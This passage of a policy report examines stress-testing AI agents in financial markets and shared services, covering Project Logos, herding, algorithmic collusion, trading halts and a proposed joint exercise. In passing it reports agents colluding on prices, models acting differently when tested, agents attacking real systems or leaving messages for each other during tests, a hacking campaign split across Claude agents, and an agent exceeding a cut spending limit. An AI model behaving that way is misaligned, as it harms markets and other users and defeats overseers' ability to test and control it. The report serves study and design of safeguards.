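Testers can simulate agents that belong to other parties. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a free simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, deal with the businesses' agents and pay them. Testers can also use other developers' models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six teams of three different models with teams of identical models. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but they did slightly better at the basic tasks, so their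 total score was only 0.8 points lower. Mixing models does not seem to be dangerous in itself, at least when the models share a goal.

A weakness of simulation is that the tester still has to decide how the other parties behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tried to reproduce a cooperation experiment with human players. The simulated group matched some of the overall pattern, including an early fall in cooperation that later levelled off, but individual agents reacted to their neighbours differently from people. Different model families also produced markedly different levels of cooperation. A simulation can therefore match past group results and still give the wrong answer when conditions change. Anthropic met a related problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. It called the result inconclusive, partly because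 the model's targets were simulated.

Few real agent ecosystems exist, so evidence from them is thin. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, is perhaps the closest thing to a field study, in which agents had email accounts, chat and file access in a live laboratory for two weeks. But the agents dealt with twenty AI researchers who knew they were in an experiment, and no business depended on the outcome. Most of the other results come from games. They make it plausible that agents of different operators will cause problems that each operator misses, but they give little idea of how often.

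### Which failures need a shared exercise

A developer can test on its own whether an agent helps criminals, obeys instructions hidden in a web page or colludes with copies of itself. A shared exercise would be a slow and expensive way to repeat those tests.

Other problems need shared information more than a joint exercise. Regulators can ask operators how many of their agents depend on a given provider. Two companies whose agents trade with each other can agree in advance on limits, monitoring and whom to call when something goes wrong, as Solomon recommends. Developers could compare records of attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. All the tasks passed through Anthropic's systems, so it could at least try to connect them. If the group had used several developers' models, each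 developer would have seen only some of the tasks.

The strongest case for a shared exercise is a shortage in which every operator has a sensible plan, but whether it works depends on what the others do. Suppose three companies' shopping agents use the same payment service, and all three switch to the same backup service if it fails. The backup can handle 100 payments a second. Each company tests the switch separately by sending the backup 40 payments a second, and the test succeeds. When the main service fails, the backup receives 120 payments a second, which is more than it can handle.

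## Central banks' simulations of AI agents in financial markets

Hardly any firms let AI agents trade yet, so a central bank would learn little by asking firms what their agents would do in a crisis, the way the Bank of England asked 50 firms what their managers would do. Central banks have instead begun to build artificial markets and fill them with their own agents.

### How regulators came to connect AI agents with stress tests

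Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the subject early, in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He discussed trading algorithms that learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer has written. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), he worried that such algorithms are complex and hard to predict, and that one that maximises profit without limits might collude with others or destabilise the market. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets so far, but he named herding as a possible one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

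In January 2026 the committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The Bank's reply, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), is dated 1 April, and MPs published it two weeks later. Breeden rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, adding AI to its cyber tests, and working with other countries on simulations of trading agents. News coverage such as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) highlighted the work on herding.

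The committee had asked for tests that would make firms better prepared. None of this work quite does that, because when a central bank runs a simulation internally, it is mainly the central bank that learns from it. Breeden wrote that the Bank's AI scenarios would inform its wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises, but she didn't promise to ask firms how their own AI systems would react to a shock.

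In a June speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden said that AI made multi-round exercises more important and "should transform how we do it". She argued that regulators now had to ask not only whether each firm could use AI models well, but also whether the financial system could observe and contain what the models do. In October, Bloomberg reported that AI was among the options for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, and that the Bank had made no decision.

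In an AI-themed exercise, the Bank of England could ask firms how they would cope with a crash in the shares and debt of AI companies, which would be an ordinary SWES with a new scenario. It could instead ask what firms' AI agents would do in a crisis, which no regulator has tried. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* gives reasons for both. It warns about the complex and circular financing of AI investment, and notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

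Traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026) for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* do not expect to hand over trading to AI agents soon. They pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. If they are right, regulators have some time to experiment before much money depends on the results.

### Project Logos

The main experiment under way is Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build a simulated financial market in which AI agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers alongside other managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager divide their money between investments under controlled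 conditions.

Such a simulation usually runs in steps. At each step, the software gives every manager the latest prices, some news and a reminder of its limits. Each manager responds with a new allocation, such as 55% shares and 45% bonds. The software turns the changes into buy and sell orders and adjusts prices to reflect them before the next step. Researchers can replay the same news with different managers, which they cannot do with a real crisis.

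Suppose a manager has £60 million in shares and £40 million in bonds, and shares fall by 10%. The shares are now worth £54 million and the whole portfolio £94 million. A manager whose rule is to keep 60% in shares needs £56.4 million of them, so it buys £2.4 million. A language model that cuts the share target to 50% in response to alarming news needs only £47 million, so it sells £7 million. A market full of such models would therefore deepen a fall that a market full of these rule-based managers would soften.

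The comparison depends heavily on the rule, though. If the rule-based managers had borrowed money and wanted to keep their leverage steady, as the LDI funds did, they would sell too, and the language models might sell less than they did. Neither rule captures everything human managers do, so even if language models herd more than rule-based managers, they may not herd more than the people they might replace. Human managers already herd a good deal. In 2026, hedge funds with similar strategies in several countries' bond markets cut their positions, and the Bank of England thinks this contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

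The BIS's *Project Logos* poster lists five aims: to observe the agents' behaviour, compare it with that of rule-based managers, identify what makes agents act alike, see how far they amplify stress, and try out ways to influence them. The researchers plan to produce a working prototype and a report on its design, the experiments and what they observed. The BIS last updated its description in June 2026, when the project was still under way. It has not published results or announced how many agents will trade, which models they will use or how prices will form.

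Those details could determine the outcome because, as in the formula for forced sales, the damage depends on both how strongly agents react and how far their orders move the price.

Logos also covers only part of what the SWES covered. It is about how managers divide up their investments, but most of the cash that non-banks needed in the SWES was for margin calls, and the main mismatch was over repo loans that banks would not have made. That mismatch can't arise in Logos because its portfolio managers have no debts and no lender.

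### Do language models copy one another?

Traders can herd because they imitate one another or because they are built alike. Economists have studied imitation in the laboratory for decades, usually with a game like the following.

A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Traders take turns to buy or sell it. Each gets a private tip about its value that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. Suppose the price stays at 50 and the first two traders buy, which suggests that both had tips pointing to 100. The third trader has a tip pointing to 0. It cancels out one of the earlier tips, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is worth 100. The third trader therefore expects it to be worth 70 and buys at 50 despite the tip. Every later trader is in the same position, so two tips that may both have been wrong can lead everyone who follows to buy.

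Now suppose that the price adjusts to what the first two purchases reveal. The chance that the share is worth 100 after two good tips is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

so the price rises to about 84. The third trader still expects the share to be worth 70 and sells. When prices adjust properly, a rational trader uses their own information, and copying the others is a mistake. People often make it anyway.

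Hansen and Lee, researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, ran laboratory-style versions of classic herding studies with language models in place of people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, 2025). The models made more rational decisions than people had, relying mostly on their private information. The researchers concluded that if more investors took advice from AI, there might be fewer price bubbles caused by people following the crowd.

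But the models did imitate others when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit in settings where imitation is profitable. This can happen when the price adjusts too slowly. Suppose the dealer doesn't know whether there has been any news, and has raised the price only to 60 after two purchases. A trader who knows there has been news still values the share at 70, and so buys despite a bad tip. Hansen and Lee note that such herding can make markets more disciplined, though it may still matter for financial stability. They also found that the models had picked up some human biases. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu points out that theory can't settle whether AI will increase herding, because a computer program might have fewer human biases or might reproduce them.

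For a regulator, the design of these experiments matters more than the models' high scores. In the game above, each trader receives a different tip. Real agents may all read the same announcement in the same second, and if they are all perfectly rational and have the same goal, they will all make the same trade without copying one another. A model that scores perfectly on the test for imitation could therefore still cause herding.

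Evidence from real funds points towards more similar trading. Wong (2025), in a presentation at the European Central Bank, used monthly changes in how many shares of each asset funds held. Leaving out the controls, the comparison is

change in one fund's holding = (β₁ + β₂ × AI) × change in similar funds' holdings

where AI is 1 for a fund driven by AI and 0 for any other fund. "Similar funds" means the other AI-driven funds in the first case and the other ordinary funds in the second. If β₁ were 0.10 and β₂ were 0.05, a 10% rise in the similar funds' holdings would go with a rise of 1% at an ordinary fund and 1.5% at an AI-driven one.

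Wong found that AI-driven funds' trades were significantly more alike than those of other funds. The comparison controlled for each fund's size, age and returns, but AI may not be the cause, because managers who like AI may also like the same technology shares or buy the same data. Using AI to rank shares is also very different from letting an agent trade alone.

It is less clear that language models can stand in for human traders. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), agents traded in a simulated stock market for a year and could switch trading styles. One question was whether agents were more likely to switch to a style when more of the others used it. Overall, the agents' switching only partly matched theories of investor behaviour.

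This is less of a problem when researchers want to learn about AI traders themselves. Goldstein (2026), speaking at the same Sintra forum as Breeden, argued that results from experiments on algorithms should carry over to the real world better than those from experiments on people. Researchers could test the same trading algorithm that a firm uses, whereas an experiment on people may use students in place of fund managers. So far, however, the researchers have mostly built the agents themselves. A firm's agent would have its own data, tools and risk limits, which could affect its trades as much as the underlying model does.

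### How trading algorithms can collude without talking

Goldstein's own work is about a different danger. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied AI traders that make excessive profits by limiting their trading. As Yang's 2025 discussion of the paper explains, they used an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading model from 1985. In such models, a few traders know an asset's true value, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders.

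A simplified version shows why informed traders would like to collude. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth £12 more than its price, and every million shares bought raises the price by £1.

| What the two traders do | Millions of shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | £8 | £16 million each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | £6 | £18 million each |
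| One holds back, the other cheats | 3 and 4.5 | £7.50 | £13.5 million and £20.25 million |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by cheating. They can prevent this with a price trigger. Each trader buys 3 million shares as long as the price rises by only £6. If it rises by more, the trader assumes that the other has cheated and buys 4 million in the following rounds. Cheating then brings in an extra £2.25 million once but costs £2 million in every round of punishment, so two such rounds are enough to make it unprofitable.

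Dou and colleagues' traders were Q-learning algorithms, which keep a score for every possible action in every situation, try actions out, and adjust the scores according to the profit they make. Nobody told them to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition. When other investors' trades added little noise to the price, the algorithms used price triggers. Triggers stop working when there is more noise, because a trader can't tell whether a rival or an outsider pushed up the price.

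The algorithms still made excessive profits in noisy markets, but there the cause was a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an algorithm scores a cautious order at 18 and an aggressive one at 20, and moves a score one tenth of the way towards each new result. An unlucky trade loses 80, so the aggressive order's score drops to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. That is below 18, so the algorithm stops placing aggressive orders and gets no new results to correct the score. After a lucky trade, it would have kept placing them, and later results would have corrected the score. Scores that are too low therefore last longer than scores that are too high, which the researchers call over-pruning. If all the algorithms have this bias, they all end up trading cautiously and together earn more than they would if they competed.

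Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding requires a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the law, since a regulator would find it hard to punish a firm for an algorithm that became timid after bad luck. But the effect on the market is the same under any name. In the table, the price moves two thirds of the way to the share's true value when the traders compete and only half of the way when they hold back, so other investors trade at less accurate prices.

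These results are compatible with those of Hansen and Lee. Q-learning traders learn from scratch over many rounds in the same market, while a language model starts with tendencies from its training and may play only a few rounds. Language models can also collude, as Anthropic's competing sellers did when they fixed minimum prices. But collusion is different from imitation, and an agent that never imitates others could still learn to collude.

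Collusion is also a different problem from the one stress tests are designed to find. Traders who hold back in a calm market make it less efficient, but they don't necessarily make a crash worse. Price triggers could be more dangerous, because if an outside shock moves the price far enough, every algorithm may respond as if another trader had cheated and start trading aggressively at the same moment. Nobody has shown this in a real market, but researchers could test for it in a simulation by training the algorithms in calm conditions and then adding a shock.

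### Why agents might trade alike

Sharing a model, a prompt, data or an objective could make agents trade alike. To find out which one matters, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant.

| What the agents share | How it could lead to the same trade | What to change in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All misread an announcement in the same way | Run some agents on another developer's model |
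| Prompt | All take the same phrase about avoiding losses as a reason to sell early | Reword the prompt without changing the goal |
| Data | All react to the same news story | Give agents different news sources |
| Objective | All have to cut their risk after the same loss | Give agents different limits and time horizons |

In the most extreme case of a shared model, nearly every investor uses the same one. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) describes a simulation by the MIT economist Andrew Lo and colleagues that starts from this assumption. Klement usually avoids writing about simulations, but sees no alternative while AI-driven investors make up so little of the market.

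Shared data may matter as much as a shared model. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models. The models chose shares mainly by how much media attention the companies got. They favoured large companies and shares that had recently risen, and they didn't spread the money widely. Investors using different models could therefore have crowded into the same famous companies. The portfolios did not earn significantly more than comparable shares would have, so the extra risk brought no obvious reward.

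A regulator that required firms to use different models might reduce the swings in their combined orders only slightly. Suppose half of the variation in agents' trades comes from news they all read, a tenth comes from the model they all use, and the rest is particular to each agent. The correlation between any two agents' trades is then 0.6. If every agent switched to a different model, and the models' quirks were unrelated, the correlation would fall to 0.5. By the earlier formula for correlated mistakes, the typical swing in the combined orders of 100 equally large agents would shrink by only 9%. These shares are invented, and if the model accounted for half of the variation and the news for a tenth, using different models would help far more. Logos could help determine which case is closer to the truth.

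Agents that differ in every other way can still act alike if they share an objective. Suppose three funds use different models and usually disagree about which bonds to buy, but all three have told their agents to halve any position that has lost 10%. Once a bond falls by 10%, all three agents sell, however their models rate it. Several hedge funds in the SWES, run by human managers with similar limits, cut their positions for a similar reason.

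This also helps to explain why the experiments seem to disagree. When Hansen and Lee changed the instructions, models that had mostly relied on their own tips began to imitate others. Dou and colleagues changed the amount of noise, and the algorithms reached high profits in a different way. Neither study shows whether AI traders generally herd or collude, and a regulator would have to know the instructions and the market conditions to tell.

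### Public policy goals for trading agents

Breeden has suggested that agents' objectives could include the aims of public policy. The earlier example of five leveraged firms shows how this might work. One firm sold 16 of its assets, which lowered the price by 0.32%. The four other firms each held about 96, so each lost about 0.3, and together they lost about 1.2. The seller's objective ignores those losses. An agent could instead try to maximise

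its own profit − w × the losses its trades cause others

where w is the weight that it gives to everybody else. With w at 0, it behaves like an ordinary trader. With w at 1, it would accept up to 1.2 in extra costs to avoid the sale, for instance by raising new equity or selling over several weeks.

The firm bears those costs, while its rivals get the benefit. If only one fund gives its agent an objective that counts harm to the wider market, the other funds can sell first and at better prices. Firms would probably adopt such an objective only if a regulator required all of them to, and the regulator would then have to check what each agent actually maximises. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life.

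An agent would also need to know how much others hold and how far its own sale would move the price. The Bank of England needed confidential answers from 50 firms to estimate something similar for four markets. Many sellers in a crisis also have little choice. A pension fund that has to make a margin payment today can't postpone it, even if its agent gives weight to financial stability.

A regulator who looked only at orders could also struggle to tell agents that hold back for the public good from agents that collude. Dou and colleagues' algorithms did harm by trading less aggressively than competitors would, and the public-minded agents would place similar orders. A useful objective would probably have to apply only under stress, so someone would have to define stress. If every agent used the same definition, they would all change their behaviour at the same moment, which could itself cause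 herding.

### Market-wide halts

Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stock exchanges have long had circuit breakers. American ones, for example, usually stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day.

A halt can help when the problem is speed. If agents are all selling because they misread a headline, a 15-minute halt gives people time to read it properly. Business Quarter reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee worries agents could leave firms and regulators less time to respond to a shortage of cash. But somebody still has to notice the problem and decide to act. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry and academic experts convened by the Bank and the FCA discussed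 how agents may make decisions too fast for the usual safeguards, including kill switches. An automatic trigger doesn't have to wait for a person, but it can go off by mistake.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt stops them. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a move of 5% and closed the market for the day after a move of 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers thought it had made the selling worse. Agents that know the threshold could react faster than people did, which is a good reason to test any proposed halt in a simulation before using it.

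To use a switch that stops only AI agents, regulators would have to know which orders came from agents, and firms will need to establish which system started a transaction and on whose behalf. The switch would also stop agents that are buying. Suppose agents want to sell £50 million of a bond and buy £40 million of it, while human investors want to sell £30 million and buy £20 million. With everyone in the market, sales exceed purchases by £20 million. With the agents switched off, the gap is £10 million, so the switch helps. But if the agents had wanted to buy £60 million, purchases would have matched sales, and switching the agents off would have created a £10 million gap.

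Trading halts are also much easier to impose on a stock exchange than on the markets in the SWES. Investors trade most gilts and corporate bonds through many separate dealers, and repo loans are private contracts. During a halt, repo loans would still expire and margin payments would still fall due, but funds couldn't sell bonds to raise the cash. In September 2022 the LDI funds needed days to get money from their pension schemes, so a 15-minute pause would have made little difference to them.

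## How a shared exercise for AI agents could be designed

A shared exercise would use the plans of real operators, or their actual agents, rather than agents purpose-built by researchers as in Project Logos. Nobody has held such an exercise yet, but most of its parts could be modelled on the SWES. Financial regulators also have long experience with sector-wide drills, in which staff from many firms rehearse their response to a cyber attack or a failure of computer systems.

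### The SWES, translated part by part

| Part | In the SWES | In an exercise for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 50 firms active in four markets | Operators whose agents rely on the same service, and the supplier of that service |
| Scenario | Ten days of market turmoil | An hour or a day in which a shared service fails |
| Starting state | Balance sheets on 31 October 2023 | Each agent's model version, instructions, tools, permissions and spending limits on one date |
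| Responses | What each firm would buy, sell, borrow or lend | What each agent would order, pay, retry or cancel |
| Combination | Total sales compared with what buyers would take | Total requests compared with what the service can handle |
| Second round | Lower bond prices and tighter repo | The shortage that the first answers imply |
| Report | Totals for each market and type of firm | Totals for each service |

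The organiser would choose participants that share services. For example, a hotel chain and a hospital could both take part because their agents order supplies through the same marketplace, even if they have little else in common. The supplier would also have to take part because it knows how many orders it can handle.

The scenario should describe what fails but not how the agents react. For example, it shouldn't include a backup service slowed by heavy demand, because the exercise is meant to test whether that happens. Participants also need an equivalent of the SWES rule against counting on a rescue. They could assume that the failed service stays down for the stated time and that no developer releases an emergency fix.

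The starting state is harder to specify for agents than for banks. A bank's balance sheet from the end of October is still a useful guide to its condition in mid-November, but an agent's behavior can change overnight if its developer updates the model or an employee edits its instructions.

A company's records can also be wrong about its own agent. The Gradient Institute gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. An organiser who copied the limit from the company's records would start the exercise with $10,000, although the agent was still using $20,000.

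To combine the responses, the organiser needs a rule for dividing a resource when participants request more than is available. A supplier, for example, might fill orders as they arrive, share its capacity in proportion to order size, or serve its largest customers first. The choice affects the result and how participants behave in the next round.

### Three ways to get responses

| | Asking operators for their plans | Rehearsing with staff | Running the agents together |
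|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Months of staff time, but little technology | A day or two for many senior people, after long preparation | An isolated copy of the services, many repeated runs, and checks on every agent |
| Realism | Good for fixed rules, poor for choices the agent makes itself | Good for human decisions, but much slower than agents | Good for agents' choices, if they behave as they do at work |
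| What stays secret | Models, instructions and data, though the organiser sees the plans | Almost everything technical, though other firms see how staff decide | Models and instructions, though others can observe each agent's actions |

In the SWES, the people who answered worked for the firms that would make the decisions. An operator asked for its plan has to describe how an AI agent would act without consulting it. The operator can reliably say that its software limits the agent to 40 orders a minute, but it can less reliably predict what the agent will do if half of those orders fail. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded job queue, for instance, the agents sent 2.4 million requests without being told to. Plans are still worth collecting first, because they take little effort to gather and can show that too many operators have picked the same backup.

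Britain's financial sector has rehearsed crises with its staff for more than a decade. In 2013, Waking Shark II simulated a sustained cyber attack on wholesale banking to test how firms communicated with one another and with the authorities (Finextra, *Bank of England publishes report into cyber-resilience exercise*). In November 2018, 29 of the most important firms and market infrastructures took part in a drill (Markets Media, *Bank of England sector resilience exercise*, 2019). In 2022, 50 regulated firms and the authorities held a two-day exercise (Bank of England, *SIMEX 22*, 2022). The next exercise simulated a failure so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart (Bank of England, *SIMEX 24*, 2024).

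A drill by clearing houses gives the best evidence that a joint exercise can find a shortage that separate exercises miss. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of the same imaginary member at the same time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026). They managed to carry out their procedures simultaneously. But several needed the same experienced specialists at once, such as traders who could hedge the failed member's positions, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes 2025 CCP Global Default Simulation findings*. Separate rehearsals would have missed this shortage because each clearing house would have had those specialists to itself.

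When a clearing member fails, its clients have to move to another member, which must first check who they are and where their money comes from. PostTrade 360's *Clearing system is default ready but CCP drill surfaces AML/KYC strains* reported that these checks were a key obstacle in the drill, particularly for clients that had not arranged a backup member beforehand. An agent that tries to open an account with a new supplier during an outage could face the same delay.

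The Bank of England's test of computer failures falls between asking firms for their plans and holding a drill. Firms estimate the effect of an imagined disruption, supply data and attend workshops to discuss what they would do. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank invites systemically important firms in rotation, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Companies it doesn't regulate can join as observers and advisers, which would be a convenient way to bring in AI developers.

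The 2022 edition used a scenario in which data in a retail payment system was corrupted. It found that firms should not only look for another way to make the payment but also plan to limit the harm to customers, for instance by giving them credit. The 2024 edition, which dealt with wholesale services, found that a firm can protect itself by disconnecting from a system that may have been hacked, but that this may also cut off working services that others need. Operators would face a similar choice if they suspected that a supplier's agent was compromised.

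The scenario in the 2026 edition is the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 edition will include a scenario involving frontier AI (the most capable models). That edition will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. This fits Breeden's advice that authorities should now treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely. But a firm can answer questions about an AI-assisted cyber attack without having any agents of its own.

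In the international exercises, people also respond to trouble that AI causes. The G7 countries' cyber experts held a cross-border drill on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October their finance ministers approved discussion-based drills on attacks that use frontier AI. UK authorities also planned a December exercise on coordinating during simultaneous incidents.

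Human discussion is also slow. An agent that places 40 orders a minute will place 800 while staff spend 20 minutes deciding what to do about an outage. A drill can show whether anyone has the authority to stop the agent and knows how, but not what the agent would have done in the meantime.

One method is to run the agents on a copy of the services they use, which the organiser builds with simulated suppliers that ship no goods and a payment system that moves no money. Operators could keep their agents on their own computers and connect them only through the messages the agents would normally exchange. The organiser would then see the orders the agents place but not the instructions they were given.

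Orders can still reveal a lot. A rival that watches an agent bargain may learn the highest price the agent will pay, so the organiser might use invented products and prices. An operator might also enter an agent that behaves more considerately than the one it normally uses. To detect this, the organiser could compare the agent's behaviour in the exercise with records from ordinary use.

Agents may behave differently if they detect a test. The Gradient Institute suggests telling an agent in some runs that someone is monitoring it and in others that nobody is, while keeping everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, the organiser should be wary of the results.

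The incidents at OpenAI and AISI showed that agents may also attack real systems or leave messages for one another during a test, so the organiser has to block every way out of the test environment and delete all files between runs.

One run isn't enough, because the same agent can respond differently to the same situation. If a serious shortage occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is

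0.9ⁿ

With 20 runs, the organiser still has a 12% chance of never seeing the shortage, and needs 44 runs to reduce that chance below 1%. It therefore makes sense to use plans to find the services where demand could exceed capacity, and run the agents only on those.

### An invented example: four purchasing agents

Four operators each have an agent that buys spare parts from the same main supplier at 40 orders a minute. All four have chosen the same backup supplier, which can take 100 orders a minute on top of its usual business. Each operator has tested switching to the backup on a different day, and each time the backup took all 40 orders a minute.

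In round 1, the organiser tells the operators that the main supplier has failed for ten minutes and asks what their agents would do. All four plan to send 40 orders a minute to the backup. Together they would send 160, but the backup can fill only 100, so 60 would go unserved each minute. If the backup shares its capacity in proportion to orders, each operator gets 25 parts a minute instead of 40.

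In round 2, the organiser tells everyone that the backup would not cover all the orders. A and B still send 40 each, because each expects the others to cut back. C and D each halve their orders to 20 and leave the less urgent ones until the next day. The total drops to 120, which is still 20 too many.

| Stage | What each operator can see | What only the organiser can see |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | Its own 40 orders a minute, all served | Nothing, because the exercise has not begun |
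| After round 1 | Its own plan and, once the organiser announces it, a shortage at the backup | All four operators chose the same backup, and 60 of their 160 orders go unserved |
| After round 2 | Its own revised plan and the news that the backup is still short | Two operators halved their orders and two did not, and 20 of the 120 orders go unserved |

The backup supplier also has only part of the information. It knows its capacity and has seen four successful tests, but it has no reason to expect all four operators to need it in the same minute.

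C and D are worse off for cutting their orders. The backup now fills five sixths of each order, so A and B get about 33 parts a minute each, while C and D get about 17, down from 25 in round 1. An operator that expects this has a reason to keep its orders at 40, or even to order more than it needs.

A different rationing rule would remove that incentive. Suppose the backup divides its capacity equally and gives any unused share to the other operators. C and D then get all 20 of the parts they order, and A and B get 30 each. The organiser could try this rule in a third round. An operator couldn't work out its equal share alone, because that depends on how many others order from the backup.

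The second round also doesn't add any parts. The operators need 160 a minute and the backup can supply 100, so 60 orders have to wait in either round. In round 1, all 60 fail unexpectedly. In round 2, 20 fail, and C and D postpone 40 that they have decided can wait a day. This helps the hospital that needs a part now, but counting only failed orders would exaggerate the improvement.

The organiser has to be careful about what it announces between rounds. If it tells A that orders totalled 160, A can subtract its own 40 to learn that the other three sent 120 between them. With only two participants, the same subtraction would reveal the rival's exact plan.

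### What to measure

**The shortfall that appears only in the combined run.** This is

orders unserved when all the agents act together − the sum of orders unserved when each acts alone

In the example, the difference is 60 a minute in round 1 and 20 in round 2. The subtraction removes faults that an operator could have found on its own. If A's agent also sent five orders a minute to a wrong address, those orders would fail in both kinds of test and cancel out.

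The organiser can measure how much one agent affects the others by replacing it with a standard agent and repeating the run. *CEO Arena* (2026) did this with AI-run companies that compete in a simulated market. Its main evaluation had 27 runs with eight companies each. *CEO Arena* found that an agent could do better for its own company while the market as a whole did worse.

Suppose the organiser replaces A's agent in round 1 with one that sends only 20 orders. The total falls to 140. A gets 14.3 parts a minute instead of 25, and each of the others gets 28.6 instead of 25. A's extra 20 orders had therefore gained it 10.7 parts a minute that would otherwise have gone to B, C and D. A test of A's agent alone would have shown that it was good at getting parts, but not that the others got fewer as a result.

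**The number of wrong expectations.** The organiser asks each operator what it expects to get from the others, then counts the cases where it would get less. In round 1, all four operators expected 40 parts a minute and got 25, a shortfall of 15 each. In round 2, all four are still wrong if they expect the backup to fill their whole orders, but the shortfall is only about 7 parts each for A and B and about 3 each for C and D. The organiser should therefore record the size of the errors as well as the number.

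The exercise should also record whether participants' mistaken expectations were too cautious or too optimistic. In the SWES, overestimating margin calls did no harm, but counting on repo that no bank would provide could have.

A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each provider's share. If all four operators use one backup, the sum is 1. If C and D choose a second backup, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the shortage disappears if that backup can also take 100 orders a minute. The organiser can calculate the same sum for models. If three operators use one model and the fourth uses another, it is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

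This measure treats two models as completely different even if they make many of the same mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes an "AI Monoculture Index" that multiplies three estimates, one of which reflects how similar the models are. The index therefore falls if firms switch to models that behave differently, but not if they only switch brands.

Similarity matters because adding more agents doesn't dilute a fault that they share. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, proves that when agents share a model, the worst losses stay above a minimum level however many agents there are. The earlier formula for correlated mistakes shows a similar effect. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 agents to 10,000 barely reduces the daily swings in the share of agents that make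 the mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the swings would shrink to a tenth of their size.

**Time to recover.** Suppose unserved orders in the example wait in a queue. In round 1 the queue grows by 60 orders a minute and reaches 600 by the end of the ten-minute failure. The main supplier then takes all new orders while the backup clears the queue at 100 a minute, so recovery takes six minutes. In round 2 the queue reaches 200 and recovery takes two minutes, though C and D still have 400 postponed orders to place the next day. If the agents kept resending failed orders instead of waiting, recovery would take longer because the backup would also have to handle the duplicates.

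Recovery times are easier to judge against a maximum acceptable time. For payments, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has an impact tolerance, the amount of disruption it is prepared to accept, which it revised after the 2022 cyber test. A first exercise for agents would probably have to report recovery times without such a standard.

### Published proposals for joint tests

The Gradient Institute has made the most developed proposal. When agents from several organisations work together, no organisation can test the whole system, because it can't inspect the others' agents or put them in its own test environment. The institute calls this the "joint evaluation gap". It suggests that organisations whose agents share an environment, such as an online marketplace, agree to mandatory joint tests. The marketplace would provide an isolated copy of itself, and the participants would share the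 results.

Where that is impossible, the institute suggests simulated partner agents as a weaker substitute. In the example, A would have had to guess that three other buyers had chosen the same backup.

This comes close to a shared exercise, but the institute leaves much of the design open. It lists joint tests among the controls available to organisations and makes no policy recommendations. It doesn't set out a common scenario followed by a second round in which participants revise their plans. It says that letting organisations enter their own agents would require special arrangements. It cites Scaling Trust, a programme of the British research funder ARIA, as work already under way.

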